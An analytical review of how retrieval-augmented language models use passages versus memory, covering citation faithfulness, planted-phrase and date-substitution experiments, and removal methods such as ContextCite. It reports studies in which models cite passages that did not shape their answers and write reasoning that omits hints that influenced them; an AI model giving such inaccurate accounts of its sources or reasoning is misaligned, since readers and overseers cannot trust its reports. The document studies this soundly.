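| Tuning the training of a small neural network | 60% | 90% |

On one program, the model expected its change to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In the other task, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix failed and the network's error rose. Chacón Sartori concludes that good explanations are neither the source of the models' good actions nor enough to produce them.

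Neither task involved retrieved documents, and "basing" here connects an explanation with an action rather than evidence with an answer. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the tasks also differed in several ways besides how much the model could observe, so the experiment can't establish why the pattern reversed.

A more basic difficulty is that the success rates measure whether the explanations were right and whether the changes worked, not whether one led to the other. A person can act on a false theory and succeed by luck, or act on a correct diagnosis and choose a treatment that fails. In both cases the action is based on the explanation, just as a person can base a belief on a fortune cookie. To find out whether the model's explanation led to its change, a researcher would have to alter the explanation and see whether the model chose a different change.

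Chacón Sartori also reports that success fell from 33.3% to 20.0% when the model could see its last ten attempts instead of five. He takes this as further evidence, because a model that based its choices on accumulated feedback should improve with more of it. But the success rate fell from 50% to zero on one program and rose from zero to 40% on another, and these changes could easily be noise.

### An answer that disputes its own source

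Abbas and colleagues found a case that the theories of basing were not designed for. They altered a date in the retrieved passages. In 140 records, or 25.7% of the total, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included the altered date, the date it had learned in training, and a warning that the source appeared to be wrong. The four smaller models in the same family produced one such answer between them, and Llama-3.1-8B produced five. All of these models are small by current standards.

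One question was when the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired. The altered passages gave the year as 2029. The model answered that it aired on 20 December 2029, cited two passages, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be errors.

In about four fifths of the 140 records, the altered date was an ordinary year that conflicted only with what the model knew, so the model wasn't only reacting to impossible dates. It still objected in 43 records when the researchers moved dates by just two to five years, and in 193 when they moved them by more than a century. The researchers compiled their list of objecting phrases after reading this model's answers, so they may have missed objections that other models worded differently.

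Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, because each one asserts the altered date. Leaving them out would raise the model's share of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. People who judged a sample of answers without seeing the labels often disagreed with them. The majority verdict differed from the automatic label on 20 answers, including 15 that followed the passage while objecting to it, which the judges attributed to memory.

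On a purely causal account, the passage is the basis for "2029", since the model could hardly have got that year anywhere else. Most of the other theories imply that it is not. Tolliver requires the person to believe both the reason and the conclusion, and a model that suspects a mistake apparently believes neither. Korcz would say that the model has rejected its reason, although "might be an error" is a rather weak rejection. Ye doubts that anyone can base a belief on something they think makes that belief likely to be false. The model's case is strictly different, because it may accept that the passage would settle the matter if true, and doubt only that it is true.

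Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the claims in the answer. The model reports that the passages give 2029, and it bases this report on them in every sense, because they caused it and are excellent evidence of their own contents. The model also repeats a claim about the world, that the show ended in 2029, but doesn't clearly endorse it. Its objection draws on both the passages and its memory, since it had to compare the two. A single label for the whole answer has to ignore at least one of these claims.

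The wording of the *Jersey Shore* answer is still poor. The model stated 2029 flatly, with citations, and expressed doubt only afterwards, so someone who stopped at the first sentence would believe a false date. "The passages say 2029, but this looks wrong" would have made clear which claim was based on the passages.

These objections are also the best sign in the experiment that a model can assess a passage as evidence and not merely absorb it. But they appear only when the passage conflicts with the model's memory. If both give 1932 for the bridge, the model has nothing to object to, whether it assessed the passage and found it sound or ignored it.

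## Do a model's citations show where its answer came from?

When a retrieved page and a model's memory agree, the answer alone can't show which of them the model used. A citation seems to show this, since readers can take it as the model's own statement of its source. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wallat and colleagues class a citation that a model writes along with its answer as a self-explanation, like the reasoning that many models write out before answering.

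One definition of a faithful citation distinguishes the cited words from the full claim they belong to. In an answer about penguins, the cited word might be "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A faithful citation must point to a retrieved passage that both supports the claim and causally influenced it.

Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation, since no single test settles whether a passage influenced a claim. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer another way, such as from memory. If someone adds irrelevant passages and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

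The requirement about altered passages sensibly allows for overdetermination, since a model may fall back on its memory when someone edits the page. But this makes the requirement hard to test, because a model that had ignored the page all along would give the same output. Wallat and colleagues thought existing methods for examining a model's internal processes were inadequate for this, so they tested only the requirement about irrelevant passages.

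### Citing during or after writing

Wallat and colleagues call citations unfaithful by design when a separate search adds them to a finished answer. This is slightly too strong by their own definition. If a model takes the date 1932 from a page and the later search happens to return that page, the citation is faithful. But the match is a coincidence, because the search would have returned the same page if the model had answered from memory.

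Developers can have good reasons to add citations after writing an answer. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that do this with four that cite during writing. Human evaluators judged that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of the answers with later citations, compared with 69% of the others. The paper compared support, coverage and speed, but not how well the citations show where an answer came from. A developer who followed it could easily choose the design whose citations give less information about this.

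Writing the answer and citations together may help less than one would expect. A model generates text in order and normally puts a citation marker after the words it belongs to. A marker that follows "1932" can't have influenced the date, so the model may still be post-rationalising. Abbas and colleagues report that van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found that shallow heuristics in one small model produced citations in parallel with the answer.

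Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the developer documentation for a commercial system, describes two ways of adding citations. By default, the model finishes its answer and then adds them. In "fast" mode, they appear inline, according to Cohere "at the exact moment the model uses" a source. But customers can only observe when the model writes the citation, and it may have used the source earlier or not at all.

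### "Carl Weathers" in a speech by Nixon

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers from documents. They asked it 1,444 questions from Natural Questions and gave it five Wikipedia passages for each. Following Cohere's prompt, the model predicted which passages were relevant, then which ones it should cite, then wrote an answer without citations, and finally wrote one with citations. The researchers count this as citing during writing, although the model had already written a complete answer without citations. In hundreds of cases, the model cited fewer passages than it had selected for citation.

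The researchers then inserted phrases from the model's answers into other passages. For example, the model had said that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. They added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and ran the model again with this passage in its input. It gave the same answer, but now cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

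They used three kinds of passage and counted only the runs in which the model repeated its original phrase (63–70% of all runs).

| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Runs that repeated the phrase | Runs that cited the planted passage for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
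| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

If we count the discarded runs as not citing the planted passage, the shares fall to about 9%, 39% and 35%. Even then, a few words were often enough to get the passage cited. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is common and that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful.

### From planted passages to ordinary citations

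That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model still cited its two original passages, and the test is not evidence against either citation.

The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. A model could read in one passage that Weathers played Creed, answer from that passage, and then cite every passage containing his name. It would cite the Nixon speech and so misreport its sources, even though memory played no part in the answer. Another model could answer from memory and then check which passages support what it wrote. It would ignore the Nixon speech and pass the test, although all its citations are post-rationalised. The test detects whether a model chooses citations by matching words, which it can do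 whether it answered from the passages or from memory. Abbas and colleagues similarly describe the test as detecting citations without support, whereas their own experiment tests for answers produced without the passages.

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the planted passages could have produced the answers. For runs in which the model had cited a planted passage, they reran the model with only that passage. It repeated the original phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with roughly 30–40% when it had only the passages it originally cited. The researchers infer that most of the planted passages did not contain the claim. They had expected a rate near zero for the planted passages and a higher one for the originals. Their possible explanations for the results include the model's memory, the planted words acting as a hint, and the general instability of generated text.

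These results count against the view that the model mostly answered from memory. A model that remembered who played Apollo Creed and answered from memory regardless of its passages should still have named Carl Weathers when given only Nixon's speech. In most such cases, Command-R+ did not repeat its earlier phrase. This suggests that the passages often affected the answers, but a model trained to answer from documents may also withhold what it remembers when the documents lack the answer.

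In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the planting test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They planted four words from the model's answer in a relevant passage that it hadn't cited. The model then cited that passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. In one case, it had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the plot summary instead.

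Their prompt allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original citation to cite the planted passage, whereas Command-R+ could add another. This may partly explain why their rate was so far below 57%, though the models and the counting rules also differed.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked what the model cited when they planted nothing, and the comparison shows that a raw count can mislead. In one test, they chose passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, so the model cited them 100% of the time without planted words. When they planted words in these passages, the model cited them somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time. Taken alone, that figure would look like severe post-rationalisation.

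They call roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions unfaithful, which again treats the model's response to planted text as if it measured the rate for ordinary citations. They also acknowledge that, because the planted words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to answer from the passages.

### Citations on answers from memory

A more direct approach is to find answers that came from memory and count how many have citations. Abbas and colleagues identified such answers by changing a fact in the passages and seeing whether the model still gave the original. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation. Each model's rate was within a few percentage points of its rate for answers from the passages. The two smallest models cited much less often, whichever source they used.

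Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage for all 35 of its answers from memory and for 373 of its 390 answers from the passages. Answers from memory made up 8.2% of all 425 answers and 8.6% of the 408 with citations, so the presence of a citation was almost no help in telling where an answer came from.

However, these were all conflict cases. In one, the researchers had changed the year in two passages to 1866, but the model still cited them after writing that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, when Tughril Beg founded it. This isn't strictly post-rationalisation, because the passages contradict the date. They may still support the founder's name, and a citation at the end of a sentence doesn't show which part it is for. If a model cites passages this readily even when they disagree with its answer, it probably also does so when they agree, and those citations would look correct. The experiment can't show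 how often models answer from memory when the passages agree with what they remember.

Required citation formats often give a model no way to indicate that it answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt, for example, required a citation at the end of every sentence, or the reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest allowing "model memory" as an explicit source, but that would help only if models can report accurately which source they used.

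### Do models report what influenced them?

Experiments on the reasoning that models write before answering give some reason to doubt that citations show where an answer came from. In a 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

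Young used the same types of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not inevitable. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, people who read only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

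These rates don't transfer directly to citations, because the errors differ. The reasoning omits something that influenced the answer, whereas a post-rationalised citation names a source that did not influence it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers and found something closer to post-rationalisation. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked the reverse, it often wrongly said no again. It then argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, apparently choosing its argument to fit the answer.

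By their fairly strict criteria, this happened in 13% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The researchers concede that they haven't established cause and effect. A differently worded question may lead a model to recall different facts, and those facts may determine the answer. A similar doubt applies to citations, since a passage may prompt a model to remember a fact, which it then cites the passage to support.

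Written reasoning has an advantage over citations because it comes before the answer and can influence it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that the order alone doesn't prove it did. The paper tested this by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the model's answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably settled on the answer before finishing its reasoning. Cutting off a citation marker can't provide a similar test, because the model has already written the claim.

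### Citations by search agents

Search agents choose their own searches and often read many pages before they answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three that were trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers, and detected no improvement in their citations. On Natural Questions, the agents cited planted passages for 12.8–14.7% of claims, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The experiment could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points, and the agents had to work from five fixed passages instead of running their own searches. Still, the result isn't surprising, since the training did not reward accurate citations.

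Many citations by search agents don't even support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then checked the pages they cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39–77% of the pages supported the specific claim. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools 150 times instead of twice, the share of pages supporting the claim fell from 79% to 17%. Newer models have since replaced these. The software also treated each citation as covering any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which may have made some results look worse than they were.

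*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most cited URLs came from the model's search results, while less than 1% to 5%, depending on the platform, came from its memory. But a model can still settle on an answer first and then cite a page it has just found to justify it, so a link's origin doesn't show how the model used the page.

In larger systems, the agent that writes the report may never see the original pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined systems in which some agents search and take notes, and another, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that the material it received did not fully support, and the rest were citation mistakes.

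One kind of citation mistake is "uncited input reliance", in which the orchestrator uses a note that has no citation. To identify it, the researchers had a language model look for text in the orchestrator's input that supported the claim. This measures support rather than reliance, because the orchestrator might have already known the claim and written it without using the note.

When several pages support the same claim, an agent's choice between them can depend on their layout. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded the searches of a GPT-5.4 agent and found 113 pairs of pages that appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page in each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, and had the agent write its answer again with everything else unchanged. The agent cited the structured version an average of 0.5 more times per answer. It was less clear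 whether structure made the agent more likely to cite the page at all. In one pair, both pages stated that a passport must be valid for six months. The agent cited the unchanged page every time, but it never cited the rewritten page in prose and cited it three or four times when it was structured.

When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed, so chance also played a part. These results don't prove that the citations were unfaithful. The agent may have relied more on the structured page because it was easier to use, and it may have used different pages on different runs. Or it may have used both pages equally and given more credit to the one with headings, which would produce the same citations.

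## What does editing the evidence reveal?

Citations are a poor guide to where an answer came from, so researchers can instead use the substitution test, in which they change the retrieved text and ask the question again. Suppose they edit the passages about the Sydney Harbour Bridge to change its opening year from 1932 to 1957. A model that now answers "1957" almost certainly took the year from the passages, and one that still answers "1932" probably took it from memory. The test shows quite directly how a model responds when its evidence changes, but it is less clear what it shows about the original answer, which the model wrote when the passages still gave 1932.

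### How the test works

In the version that Abbas and colleagues use, a program takes these steps:

1. It asks the question with the retrieved passages in the input and records the answer.
2. It looks for a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips the case if the question contains the value too, since the model could then read it there.
3. It replaces the value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
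4. It asks the question again with the edited passages.
5. It labels the new answer. The false value means that the model used the passages, and the original value means that it used memory. If neither appears, the program discards the case.

An answer that gives the false value while objecting to it, as the largest Qwen model's often did, counts as coming from the passages.

The test goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). In one example, the researchers changed a passage so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and defined a memorisation ratio

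$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer after the edit and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio rose with size in models of 60 million to 11 billion parameters. One model, which the researchers had trained on questions about news articles, kept the original answer up to 75% of the time.

The edit has to change every passage that states the fact. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), researchers varied how many passages they edited for one set of questions. When they edited a quarter of the passages, the system gave the original answer 67% of the time and the substitute 10%. When they edited all of them, it gave the substitute 68% of the time and never gave the original answer. Someone who had missed some of the passages would have wrongly concluded that the system was answering from memory.

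### Six small models and a changed date

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 800 factual questions from the ASQA dataset, with five passages per question. About 70% of the answers contained a value that the program could edit. By default, it moved dates by 18 to 40 years.

| Model | Kept the original value | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
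| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

The models mostly followed the passages, even when the result was absurd. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it came out on 29 June 1967.

Larger Qwen models kept the original value more often after the edit, though the three largest are hard to tell apart. Llama kept it more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so the family matters too. One simple explanation is that larger models know more, since a model that has never learned a date can't give it from memory. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 13.2% of the 220 cases where it could produce that value without any passages, and in 2.9% of the 205 cases where it could not.

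Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same problem in 31 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Their basic prompt stated a falsehood, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. On questions about who wrote a book, some of the smaller models never gave the remembered answer, which makes them seem to follow the context every time. But they couldn't name the author without the false statement either. Larger models also relied more on memory for capitals and official languages, which most of the models knew. The correlation with size was weaker for these questions (0.48 and 0.43, against 0.81 for authors), so missing knowledge probably explains some but not all of the trend.

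The program may edit a value that isn't the answer to the question. When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B named Jerry Reed and dated the film to 1977, although the edited passages gave 1952. The test labels this as an answer from memory, but the edited date provides no evidence about where the actor's name came from.

### The year in the title

The first version of the experiment gave much higher rates. The program had edited the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the program labelled the answer as coming from memory. For 31% to 95% of the answers with that label, depending on the condition, the true value was still in a title or in the question. Correcting this reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to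 15.7% for Llama.

Human judges found the mistake in an early check. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and 15 of those disagreements came from titles. After the correction, three judges each assessed 120 answers from the 14B model, and each agreed with the program 77–82% of the time. They agreed with one another about as often (75–81%), so the remaining disagreements with the program may come from hard cases as much as from bad labels.

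The analysis excluded 19% to 24% of cases because the new answer contained neither value. This could affect the results, since nobody knows whether memory played a larger part in those cases. The number of worked examples in the prompt also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 5.4% of cases with no examples and 12.6% with four. The number of passages made no clear difference.

The distance of the edit mattered most. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test on two models with smaller and larger changes to the dates.

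| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the test partly measures how implausible the false date is, and that "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes the result better than provenance does.

### What makes larger models follow an edit?

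*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five larger models, which newer ones have since replaced, on 450 questions, mostly about films and books. Each prompt began with one sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Without the sentence, they answered 52% and 62% of the questions correctly, so they repeated wrong answers even to many questions they could answer. On the most famous third of the subjects, both still followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time.

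The models were less likely to go along with the same sentence if they had already answered the question and it was then introduced as a new source that disagreed. The rates fell to 85% and 84%. The subject's fame now made a difference, with Claude giving up its answer for 95% of the obscure subjects but only 72% of the famous ones.

Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence every time when instructed to use only the document. When instructed to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8% and DeepSeek V3 71%. Prompts in RAG systems usually resemble the first instruction, so a developer who ran the substitution test on such a system might well find almost no answers from memory, in large part because of the prompt.

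Instructions don't always determine whether a model answers from the passage or from its own knowledge, though. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested this with whole passages and multiple-choice questions. Some passages contradicted the model's belief plausibly, such as one that attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to the planet's gravity. Others did so implausibly, such as one that attributed the grooves to a dance party. When told to use only its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose the answer it believed 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its belief.

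The way a prompt presents a false fact can matter as much as the fact itself. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models became more likely to follow it. Changing only the wording of the question shifted one model's use of memory by 95 percentage points. Even inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised how often one small model followed the statement from 29% to 93%, though it lowered the rate for some others. A percentage measured with one prompt is therefore not a stable property of the model.

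Researchers disagree about which facts make models least likely to change their answers when given new text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* reports that models most consistently resist new text about facts that change over time or are open to dispute, and that this predicts resistance better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity predicted resistance and the frequency of edits to a subject's database entry did not. His questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film, so both results may be right. If the first result holds generally, it is a problem for RAG, because changing facts are a main reason to retrieve documents.

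### When the model does its own searching

A search agent can keep its answer after an edit because it never opened the edited page, a problem that doesn't arise when the passages are already in the input. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected questions that models had answered wrongly without documents. They then put the wrong answer into the conversation and let two agents search for the right one. Placing the page with the right answer at the top of the first results often had little effect because the agents didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the input raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage.

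Nemotron also made errors when the passages it was given contained the right answer. In a separate experiment without search, its accuracy fell by 16 points when its own wrong answer appeared earlier in the conversation as a confident statement. Good judgement might explain why a model resists passages that give an absurd date, but it can't explain the resistance here, because the passages correctly contradicted the model's memory.

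In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) separated evidence that an agent didn't read from evidence that it read but didn't follow. They built small invented worlds, so the agents couldn't answer from memory, and put a document supporting a wrong answer first in the search results. Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the runs in which it didn't open the document supporting the right one, and in none of the 58 runs in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the right document. Memory can't explain those errors, so a model can fail to follow a document because it relies on another one instead.

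What agents find also affects how they use their memory. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of a set of hard search questions correctly in at least one of four attempts with no tools. When it could search a collection from which researchers had removed all the supporting documents, its score fell to 8.0%. All six models compared did worse with this search than with none. The paper concludes that agents mostly use search to confirm their own guesses. The models may also have followed misleading documents, or been unwilling to give an answer they couldn't confirm. Under any of these explanations, the documents affected how the models used their memory.

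### From the edited passages back to the original ones

That is a problem for the substitution test, which uses a model's behavior after an edit to infer how it produced its original answer. The inference is sound only if the model produces both answers in the same way.

Korcz's lamp shows how this can fail. Its timer is set for seven, and a person in the room is the backup. To find out whether the timer is responsible for turning the lamp on, we set it to eight. At seven the person notices that the room is dark and switches the lamp on. Because the lamp came on at the usual time, we wrongly conclude that the timer never mattered, though the person stepped in only because we had changed it.

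We can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Suppose the person has always switched the lamp on just before the timer would have. When they see that the timer is now set to eight, they assume that someone wants the lamp on later and leave it alone. The lamp comes on at eight, and we wrongly conclude that the timer turned it on every previous evening too.

Language models appear to make the first kind of mistake possible quite often. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked GPT-4o, now an old model, for the maximum daily dose of a drug called olanzapine for a certain use. Without a document, it answered 20 mg. With a document that gave the correct figure of 30 mg, it answered 30, so the document clearly made the difference. Wu and colleagues then changed the figure in the document:

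| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
| --- | --- |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

Three of the four edits made the model answer from memory, even though its original answer had not come from there. The switch is visible here because the model's memory disagreed with the correct document. If it had remembered 30 mg, the same three edits would have produced "30 mg", and the test would have wrongly attributed the original answer to memory.

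When a model keeps its original answer after the evidence is edited, even the second answer may not have come from memory alone. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash passages with one name swapped for another. It answered 58% of the questions correctly with these false passages and 44% with no passages. Apparently the rest of the text helped it work out or recall the right answer.

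The second kind of mistake is harder to catch because the model's answers don't show it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 values without passages, and it abandoned 191 of them when the passages changed. It may have taken all 191 from the original passages, or it may have answered from memory each time and switched only when the edited passages contradicted it. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) offers some evidence that models register contradictions. It reports that statements conflicting with a model's memory produce measurably different internal states from statements that agree with it. An edit that contradicts the model's memory therefore changes the model's internal state as well as the date in the passage, though this doesn't prove that the model then chooses its answer differently.

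A little algebra shows how much depends on the assumption. Leave aside answers that came from both sources. Let $m$ be the share of original answers that came from memory, $k_M$ the chance that the model keeps such an answer after the edit, and $k_P$ the chance that it returns to the original value although the passage had produced it. The test then measures

$$R = m\,k_M + (1-m)\,k_P$$

It equals $m$, the quantity of interest, if $k_M = 1$ and $k_P = 0$. But the 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B fits very different histories equally well:

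| Original answers from memory ($m$) | Kept if from memory ($k_M$) | Kept if from the passage ($k_P$) | Measured rate ($R$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.2% | 100% | 0% | 8.2% |
| 0% | n/a | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 52% | 13% | 3% | 8.2% |

In the last row, the model answered from memory whenever it could (220 of the 425 cases) but followed most of the edits. The test can't rule this out, so the share of answers that came from memory could be higher or lower than the measured rate.

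The effect of distance confirms that the assumption fails in at least some cases. The model wrote its original answers before anyone edited a passage, so the source of those answers can't depend on how far the researchers later moved the date. Yet the rate for this model is 4.6% with small changes and 16.3% with large ones. At least one of these figures must differ from the true rate for the original answers by about six points or more.

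Editing the passage is a better test than removing it, because memory and the edited passage give different years, and the new answer usually shows which one determined it. But McCain's condition for an actual cause requires holding the role of memory fixed, which neither editing nor removal does.

The result fits Swain's theory better. A model that follows an edit despite remembering another year could surely have taken the year from the original passage if it had remembered nothing. That comes close to his requirement that the reason *would* have caused the belief. The shop with the refund policy also needs to know this, since a model that accepts an edit from 30 days to 14 will probably accept a real change of the same kind. The substitution test is very good evidence of how a system will treat corrected documents, but much weaker evidence of how it produced the answers it has already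 given.

### Better edits

Researchers can reduce the first kind of mistake by varying the size of the edits. Wu and colleagues multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century in either direction. The models followed the documents less often when the changes were larger and when they had been more confident in their own answer. A test of the bridge question could use 1931, 1935, 1957 and 1832. A model that rejects only 1832 is probably reading the passage and judging whether the date is plausible. The edited passage should also be consistent, because a reader who sees that work began in 1923 and took nine years can work out 1932 even if the completion date has been changed.

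Even the smallest edit still creates a conflict, so grading can bring $k_P$ closer to zero but can't show that $k_M$ is 1.

Invented entities provide a different control. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of documents, one about real people and places and the other with the same facts under invented names. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale. Without documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and almost zero on those with invented names. Given all the necessary documents, they did at least as well with invented names as with real ones, so they could evidently get the answers from the documents without relying on memory.

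If a developer gave the bridge an invented name in both the question and the passages, the model would have to take the date from the text. The developer could then measure how often the model misreads a passage or rejects a date as absurd for any bridge. This control can't show how often the model would reject 1957 because it remembers 1932, or whether it reads the date in a passage when it already knows one. The developer should also supply the passages directly. In *SynthWorlds*, the retrieval software found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented, which by itself made the models look more dependent on memory.

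A third kind of edit avoids conflict between the passage and the model's memorized answer. Longpre and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". They did this to check whether harmless changes would disrupt a model's answers, but the edit could also test cases where the passage and the memorized answer agree. If a model that normally answers "Saint Peter" switches to "Simon Peter" when the passage uses that name, the passage has influenced the answer. The influence may extend only to the wording, however, since the model could identify the saint from memory and take only the name from the passage.

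## What do removal tests and probabilities reveal?

An edited passage can contradict a model's memory, and the contradiction may change how the model answers. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the facts unchanged and measuring how the model's probabilities change when some or all of the retrieved text is removed. But removing a passage doesn't remove the model's memory, so the main difficulty is overdetermination, where the passage and the memory would each be enough to produce the answer.

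### Deleting one passage at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) scores each passage by its necessity, $N(d)$, the drop in the log-probability of the model's original answer when only that passage is removed. To measure this, a program feeds the model its original answer and reads off the probability of each token in turn, so the model doesn't write a new answer.

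Scoring 50 sentences takes 51 runs of the model. Liu and colleagues made this more than 300 times faster by reusing calculations, deleting whole paragraphs before single sentences, and substituting a small model for the large one. Using a small model could make the measurement of reliance less accurate, because small models store fewer facts. For example, the small model may need a passage to answer when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, while the large one can answer without it. On questions that require several documents, though, the two models' scores were highly correlated.

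### ContextCite's random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many pieces of text at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the input into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, giving each source an even chance of staying. Let $v_i$ be 1 if source $i$ stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Record $f(v)$, the probability of the original answer given what is left. Repeat this at least 32 times.
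4. Fit a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

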